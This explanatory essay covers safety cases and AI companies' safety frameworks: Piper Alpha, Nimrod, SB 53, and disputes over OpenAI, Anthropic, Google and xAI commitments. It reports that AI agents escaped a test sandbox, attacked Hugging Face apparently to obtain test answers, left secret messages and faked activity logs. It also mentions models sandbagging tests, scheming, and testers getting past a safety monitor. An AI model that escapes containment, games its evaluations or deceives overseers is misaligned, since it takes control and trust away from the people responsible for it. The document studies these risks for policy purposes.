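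| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training that testers tried | Users may find better tools later, or the model may deliberately do badly |
| The company will notice new kinds of attack and respond in time | Monitoring; an emergency plan | Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a product costs money |

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If each of these five claims independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59 percent. If any claim were false, the developer could no longer rely on the argument as written, though the model might still be safe.

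The puzzles also miss the harm from a larger number of attacks. They measure whether the model makes a novice more skilled, but a model that adds no skill could still let one criminal launch ten times as many attacks. Goemans and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread to the North Sea after a disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off the Scottish coast. On July 6, 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night crew didn't know this and started the pump when another failed. The leaking gas exploded, and neighboring platforms kept pumping oil and gas that fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people,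 many of whom had gathered in the living quarters to wait for rescue.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules about equipment. An operator could follow those rules without working out how a fire might spread through the whole platform. Cullen recommended that operators do this analysis and submit it as a safety case. The government also moved offshore safety inspection away from the department that promoted oil production.

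The resulting regulations date from 1992. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and must review the case regularly afterward. The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015, so this regime has not been especially prone to ossifying. Buhl and colleagues report similar approval requirements for nuclear sites, large chemical plants and railways.

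No fire or explosion on a British platform since 1992 has come close to Piper Alpha's death toll, but this is weaker evidence that the new regime works than it sounds. Britain had one such disaster in its first twenty or so years of offshore production. If the underlying rate was one every twenty years and the new regime changed nothing, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of no such disaster in the 33 years since the regulations took effect. The true rate may have been lower, because a single event is a poor basis for estimating it.

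Smaller accidents are more common and so provide more evidence, but the regulator's database of oil and gas leaks began only in 1992, so there is no comparable earlier count. Serious leaks became rarer in the following decades. But the industry had also acquired a new regulator and better equipment by then, and nobody has separated the effect of the safety cases from the effects of those changes.

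Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence from other industries on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners know the method best, but many also make a living from it, which may bias their judgment.

After two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people, Cullen heard evidence that safety cases were being used badly on the railways. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that operators relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases and included unnecessary detail. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

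### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a duct carrying very hot air, in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. Engineers created this danger gradually, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refueling equipment in about 1989.

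Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the UK government and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary.

From 2002, British military regulations required a safety case for every type of aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence team finished it, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

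Haddon-Cave found that most people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for thirty years. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At the handover meetings, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the job. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

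The safety case listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 as hazard H73. BAE Systems left the hazard open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". Anyone checking whether the safety case covered the duct would have found an entry for it.

The people best placed to notice the mistake were not involved. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base in Scotland, where crews flew and repaired them, knew the safety case existed. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a warning.

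Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had similar faults. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the content.

Yet Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but reform them. He wanted them to be short, written in-house and drawn up with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

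### Arguing for an answer chosen in advance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this kind of failure. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a habit known as confirmation bias. Leveson preferred the older aim of hazard analysis, which is to show how a system could be unsafe.

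Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objected that Leveson gave too much weight to the Nimrod and too little to researchers who had found benefits. Wilkinson agreed that there was no rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. For the same reasons, it is just as hard to prove that safety cases do worse than Leveson's alternative.

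Other practitioners accepted much of the criticism and changed their advice. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". Kelly also described the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers find a flaw late and, because a redesign would cost too much, look for reasons why it doesn't matter. He advised having someone skilled at challenging arguments work alongside the writer. The UK military's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod case.

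Listing defeaters can also help counter confirmation bias if authors include the damaging doubts. But a company can turn the list into a formality. It might write that harm could occur faster than its monitoring would detect it, say it will keep the matter under review, and release the model as planned.

### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in 2024. In March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would reliably avoid causing one even if it could, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. In October, Buhl and colleagues proposed a plan for using safety cases in companies and in regulation. They recommended that companies start writing them immediately but that nobody rely on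 them until the methods improved.

The British government took up the idea early. In August 2024 its AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a series of projects on safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed at the time. Its researchers helped write the cyberattack template and later sketched arguments about safeguards against misuse and about keeping an untrustworthy model under control. The institute called the template a proof of concept and said a full safety case would also have to cover matters such as staff training and the company's safety culture.

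Much of this early work concerned models too weak to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous to stop working as models improved. By late 2026 the strongest models were far too good at hacking for their developers to claim that they couldn't help with a cyberattack. Those developers have to argue instead that their safeguards work or that the model won't cooperate, and methods for testing such claims are less well established.

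Engineers can sometimes calculate that a component will be strong enough, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI systems are opaque, so evidence about them has to come from observing their behavior. That is a problem if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately do badly on a test, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Feakins and colleagues cite later work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organization, reduced the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in their tests.

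In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at York published the most thorough criticism of this literature. They argued that AI researchers had borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the practice. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly begin when a model is ready for release, and rely on tests that found no problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety.

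Their own sketch starts from two hazards: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a model that behaves well in training while hiding other aims. For each hazard, a developer records what it did during training, at release and afterward. For weapons knowledge, it might filter the training data, teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and then add further guardrails. A named person decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable or needs more work. British law usually sets the standard at "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company can stop reducing a risk only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

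The criticism is fair about timing. A developer that first writes its argument after training can't use it to change the training data, and has already spent most of the money. But the older practice can also fail. BAE Systems and QinetiQ, both experienced defense companies working in that tradition, produced the Nimrod safety case. The usual standard is also difficult to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release carried even a negligible chance of ending human civilization, multiplying the chance by the harm would make the risk look infinite.

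They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could turn accepted arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to be adapted to each system. Buhl and colleagues had proposed, more narrowly, that regulators use safety cases to learn which safeguards work and then require those safeguards for models no longer at the frontier. That seems reasonable, since older models change less and people understand them better.

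### Risk reports instead

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A company would publish the significant evidence about its current and near-future catastrophic risks without having to conclude that they are acceptable. The report would cover security incidents, misbehavior by models, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Outsiders could then judge the level of risk for themselves.

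Greenblatt mainly worried that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe puts them in the wrong frame of mind, much as Leveson had argued. The problem is worse when the company would release the model anyway, because there is then pressure to make the argument look good and no decision depends on whether it is right. Greenblatt doubted that companies would write serious safety cases about the most worrying risks. Experts also disagree so much about those risks that collecting evidence seemed more useful to Greenblatt than arguing for one conclusion.

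The strongest objection, which Greenblatt sets out, concerns the burden of proof. Suppose a company has run few tests and found nothing alarming. Readers of its risk report may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to go ahead. If the company had to write a safety case, it would have too little evidence to show that the model was safe, which sounds like a reason to wait. A company that controls the evidence can also choose not to look for bad news, and could benefit from that choice if it only has to write a risk report.

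Greenblatt agreed that developers should bear the burden of proof, but thought that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to stop a release. The proposed compromise was for a company to include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could criticize it. A company should also say openly when it can no longer make a convincing case.

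Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies only to the narrower AI versions. Their reply describes good practice, but Greenblatt was predicting what companies would do under commercial pressure, and the Nimrod safety case supports that prediction.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can refuse permission. An offshore operator can't run its platform if the regulator rejects its safety case. No American regulator can stop the release of an AI model on those grounds, so a developer whose safety case failed would suffer little beyond embarrassment. Under those conditions, the public probably learns more from a risk report than from a safety case. If governments gained the power to refuse, the argument for making developers prove their case would be much stronger.

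### Which uses are most open to box-checking

A developer might write a safety case to reassure the public, to get a regulator's approval or to help its own staff think. Public reassurance is the use most open to box-checking. Readers can't inspect the evidence, question the authors or reject the argument, and companies will redact details for security and commercial reasons. SB 53's ban on false statements offers little protection, because a company can accurately report the result of an easy test and conclude from it that its model is safe.

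When a safety case needs a regulator's approval, which can be worth billions of dollars, the company will write whatever it expects the reviewer to accept. Buhl and colleagues warn that because the review depends on judgment, weak cases may sometimes pass and regulators may do companies favors. But a regulator with enough skilled staff can demand a missing test and withhold approval until the results arrive, which no reader of a published document can do. If the reviewer is weak, approval may do more harm than no review, because other people stop checking once they hear that someone has approved the system. Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod's safety case had that effect, and that such documents had lulled people into a false sense of security.

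Requiring approval also carries the greatest risk of ossification. Weits and Stanghellini explain in *Misuse of safety cases* (2019) that in railway signaling, any change after approval invalidates the safety case unless the company repeats assessment and approval. They found that managing safety had come to seem the same as delivering safety cases. AI developers change their models and tools far more often than railways change their signals. Buhl and colleagues suggest building in a margin, so that one safety case covers a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, as well as a limited amount of further training. The developer would need a new safety case only after using up the margin.

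A safety case that a company writes for its own decisions is the least likely to become box-checking, because its writers gain little by impressing anyone and can admit what they don't know. Sujan et al. (2016) recommended something similar for British healthcare, where they thought safety cases would work better for explaining risks than as proof for a regulator. Buhl and colleagues propose that one team write the document and another challenge it before executives decide. This works only if the executives haven't already made up their minds. It also works less well if the writers expect a court to read the document later, since the company's lawyers will then want to remove the stated doubts that make it useful.

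## Do AI companies' safety frameworks constrain them?

Full safety cases for frontier models are still rare, but the largest American developers have published safety frameworks. A framework constrains a company if it leads the company to take a burdensome step it would otherwise have skipped. Outsiders rarely know what a company would otherwise have done, so the most useful evidence comes from models that reached a framework's threshold, after which the company had to act or explain why it hadn't.

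### Safeguards that followed a threshold

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. OpenAI promises not to release a model rated "High" in any of these areas until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT Agent, the first system it treated as High in biology, with automated monitoring for dangerous requests.

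OpenAI then prepared for the same rating in cybersecurity. In November 2025, in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it expected its models to reach High soon. The next month, testers began attacking a monitor meant to block dangerous hacking requests. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model to pass all three of the company's hacking tests. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wasn't certain that the model deserved the rating, but applied it because it couldn't rule out that the model did. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and required proof of identity from people who often used the model for risky security work. In March, OpenAI extended these protections to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

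The framework probably affected what OpenAI did, because the company anticipated the threshold and began testing safeguards before any model reached it. But the framework let OpenAI decide how good the safeguards had to be. In 1,375 hours of attempts, testers found six methods that each got past the monitor on every request in a banned set, and Britain's AI Security Institute found a fairly reliable method in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' findings did not need to delay the launch, partly because it had other safeguards.

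The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One of them, Anthropic, began applying stricter protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025, including filters that block requests about weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping these protections at least as strong.

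Evidence that a threshold delayed a release is thinner. The most striking example of restraint so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but none for hacking, so the company seems to have held Mythos back on its own judgment. The US Commerce Department ordered a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, suspended within days of its release in June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That order relied on export-control law, not on a company framework.

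### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex mostly targeted customers who might misuse it. But when OpenAI uses a model widely in-house, its framework also provides for safeguards against misalignment, where a model works against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model that is good at hacking could, for example, copy itself out of the company's computers or sabotage research.

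Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards. SB 53, which makes companies' safety frameworks binding, had been in force for about five weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, called the allegation a possible first test of the law.

According to the Midas Project, the framework required the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

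Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on in-house use, which is meant to show that safeguards are sufficient. A few paragraphs later, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's ambiguous wording could give the impression that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards, and it promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

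Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI told Nolan that it had completed its full testing and governance process and was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that indirect tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group supported its judgment on autonomy.

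OpenAI's reading makes sense as a way to manage risk, because a model that can't carry out a long plan is less likely to escape even if it is good at hacking. It is less convincing as an account of what the company had promised. OpenAI conceded that its text could suggest a broader reading, and it published the narrower one on the day it released the model.

OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't tell whether the model's hacking ability was High, so it assumed that it was. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it relied on indirect tests and assumed that the model fell short. If it had taken the same precaution with autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

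No public ruling has settled which reading is right. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. In November, California sued over the break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and failing to follow its own internal policies. Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53, but the unfair-competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

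### Other contested thresholds

Critics say other companies besides OpenAI have also interpreted their safety frameworks to suit themselves. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's findings, describes disputes at two of them.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If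 so, the public had been able to use an unannounced frontier model for a week.

xAI had a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That could mean that the limit worked and xAI made the model more honest. It could also mean that xAI adjusted the model until it passed, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Still, xAI's number let outsiders spot the problem immediately, while the argument over OpenAI's clause needed pages of interpretation.

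### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the document would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary policy setting out what the company considers best practice.

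Gallagher objects that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without tying binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments are therefore in a document that SB 53 doesn't enforce, and the enforceable document leaves the company wide discretion. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow.

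Anthropic says it separated the documents so that its voluntary policy can focus on the risks it considers most important, and not grow with every new legal duty. This reason has some merit, because company policies and the law define the danger differently. SB 53 can apply to an incident with 51 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence, and OpenAI's framework targets harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that used one document for both purposes would have to plan for many smaller disasters or stretch its definitions.

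However, different definitions don't explain why the binding document commits Anthropic to less on the risks that both documents cover. Anthropic could have copied its chemical weapons safeguards into the compliance framework.

Promises in a voluntary document can still have legal consequences. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to them, and California's November complaint uses OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its internal policies as evidence that it misled people.

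### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its voluntary policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it couldn't. The table compares the main provisions with the text in force since July.

| | Before version 3 | Since version 3 |
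|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, regardless of competitors | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls | Company plans, plus a recommendation that every developer make "a strong argument" for safety |
| Plans for improvement | Commitments | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
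| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only in-house |

Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

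Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, which put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Coglianese and Lazer predicted the same pressure on firms that have to act on their own findings. If Karnofsky is right, the softer policy could produce more honest assessments. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose as much.

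Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard safety frameworks that became inconvenient. Every developer can also cite the collective action problem as a reason not to stop alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But all of them would act only if their rivals stopped too, and none has promised to go first.

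The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will hold such a model back if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures. In either case, a delay would hurt it relatively little. Anthropic says it fears a situation where several rivals are close and one of them is careless, but it has not promised to wait in that situation. If its case for going ahead rests heavily on what competitors are doing, it does require approval from its board and from an outside trust that helps choose the directors.

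The roadmap may be more useful than its critics allow, since ambitious goals seem to have helped federal contractors hire more women and black men even when the contractors fell short of those goals. But the government occasionally reviewed those contractors, while Anthropic will grade its own progress.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They found the frameworks' effect uncertain, partly because few outsiders had assessed whether companies complied.

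The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the most recent systematic grading of AI companies in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered, and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). For safety frameworks, they considered how well each company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Each company's overall score is the average across the six areas.

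| Company | Safety framework grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Only the first five companies in the table had published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received some credit for having safety teams.

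The reviewers' comments on who makes decisions are more informative than the grades. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A company with such arrangements can measure a danger correctly and release the model anyway. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing was finished only after broad internal use, so the testers couldn't have influenced that use.

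Anthropic received the highest grade, but one reviewer thought that by weakening its promise to pause, it had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened theirs.

The grades call for some caution. The institute can't verify what companies say, and it gives reviewers no fixed weights. It publishes only averages, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex. Outside the frameworks section, the index also considers whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. Most importantly, the grades are based on what companies have written and disclosed, and nobody has shown that companies with better frameworks cause less harm.

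### Does the law make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that SB 53 would let a company declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Careful drafting has almost no downside for a company, while a specific promise can lead to an accusation like the one OpenAI faced.

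The best evidence that this incentive matters is that Anthropic addressed many of the same risks in two documents and made the enforceable one vaguer. But Anthropic may have had other reasons, and it is only one company.

Companies were also weakening their promises before SB 53. OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors since April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests after every three months of accumulated model improvements and specified how much computing power testers should use. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also replaced the computing-power figures with general requirements because new research could make specific methods obsolete. In effect,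 Anthropic had found both ossification and box-checking in its own rules after about a year, with no regulator involved. In May 2025, days before it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring them to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by so few people added little to the risks in question.

Competition and the difficulty of writing good tests therefore explain much of the softening. The size of the fines also counts against a purely legal explanation. Gallagher notes that the maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth $730 billion, as OpenAI then was. A fine that small wouldn't make a company keep its promises, but it also wouldn't be the main reason to make fewer. Investigations, subpoenas and the risk that a private plaintiff will quote the framework in court probably worry a company's lawyers more.

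The law may also have prompted some companies to write fuller frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published them as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's report. Legal duties could plausibly raise the standard at companies that had promised little and encourage caution at those that had promised most.

A published promise can be useful even if nobody is fined for breaking it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had written down which abilities required which safeguards, then described in its system card what it had done. Five months later, reporters could go back to the same clause. Critics would have found a vaguer framework much harder to use against the company, so a lawyer might recommend one.

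Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company that is free to change its plan. OpenAI could have narrowed the clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and published a short justification. It might even have done so after the launch, because the law allows 30 days to publish a change. If OpenAI rewrites the clause as it promised, it could use a model with the same abilities throughout the company without those safeguards and still not break its framework.

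## What did the required documents reveal about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face?

In July 2026, five months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. Hundreds of the AI agents in the test escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. They spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. According to the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, the company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

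SB 53 had been in force for six months by then. OpenAI had a published safety framework and a legal duty to follow it.

### What OpenAI had written about its own tests

In May, before the breach, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers loss of control, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's controls and conduct by a model that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Agents that leave a test environment and break into another company come close to that description.

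But the document commits OpenAI to little before a release. It says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, so a company that assessed only its finished models would still comply with that provision.

OpenAI makes firmer promises in the older Preparedness Framework, but most of them apply when it releases a model or uses it widely in-house. Even the in-house promise was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the April 2025 text, said that a High rating in hacking "probably" triggered safeguards against misalignment. Only models rated Critical, the highest level, must have safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

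These promises did not cover the July test. OpenAI uses such tests to find out whether a model is High or Critical, so safeguards that depend on the rating can come too late to protect the test itself. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. That was sensible for the test, but it left isolation and monitoring as the main protections.

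OpenAI's internal monitoring seems to have lagged behind its monitoring of customers. In February, OpenAI admitted in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it checked its staff's use of the Codex models only after the fact. After the breach, it concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the attack, which implies that it had suitable tools but wasn't using them where the agents were working.

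The documents neither prevented the breach nor detected it. That doesn't show that OpenAI would have been just as safe without them, because outsiders can't see accidents that an assessment prevented. Nor can they compare OpenAI with a similar company that lacks the paperwork, since its main American rivals are under the same law.

A later episode suggests that a promise covering development can matter. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards at that threshold. But OpenAI had just been through a very public failure, and several states were threatening legal action, so it might have paused anyway.

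### Why California received no report

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers only a "critical safety incident", and the law recognizes four kinds.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No; the harm was far below 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage |
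| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), examined the fourth kind soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of its conditions uncertain.

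The first condition is deception. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an independent review in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

The exception for tests is also open to dispute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena stay closer to the law's wording, reading the exception as covering only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

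They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet, because the actual harm was slight and most improvements in a model raise the risk somewhat. But the clause concerns what the model's behavior demonstrates, and hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody ordered is evidence of something worse than a small data breach. A lawyer could argue either side in good faith, so a company that preferred to stay silent would have a credible excuse.

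The state agreed that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". He said this before the independent review described the faked logs. The office also told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

The definition was narrow from the start, so this failure isn't ossification. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. But New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the gap now exists in three states. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can test the claim.

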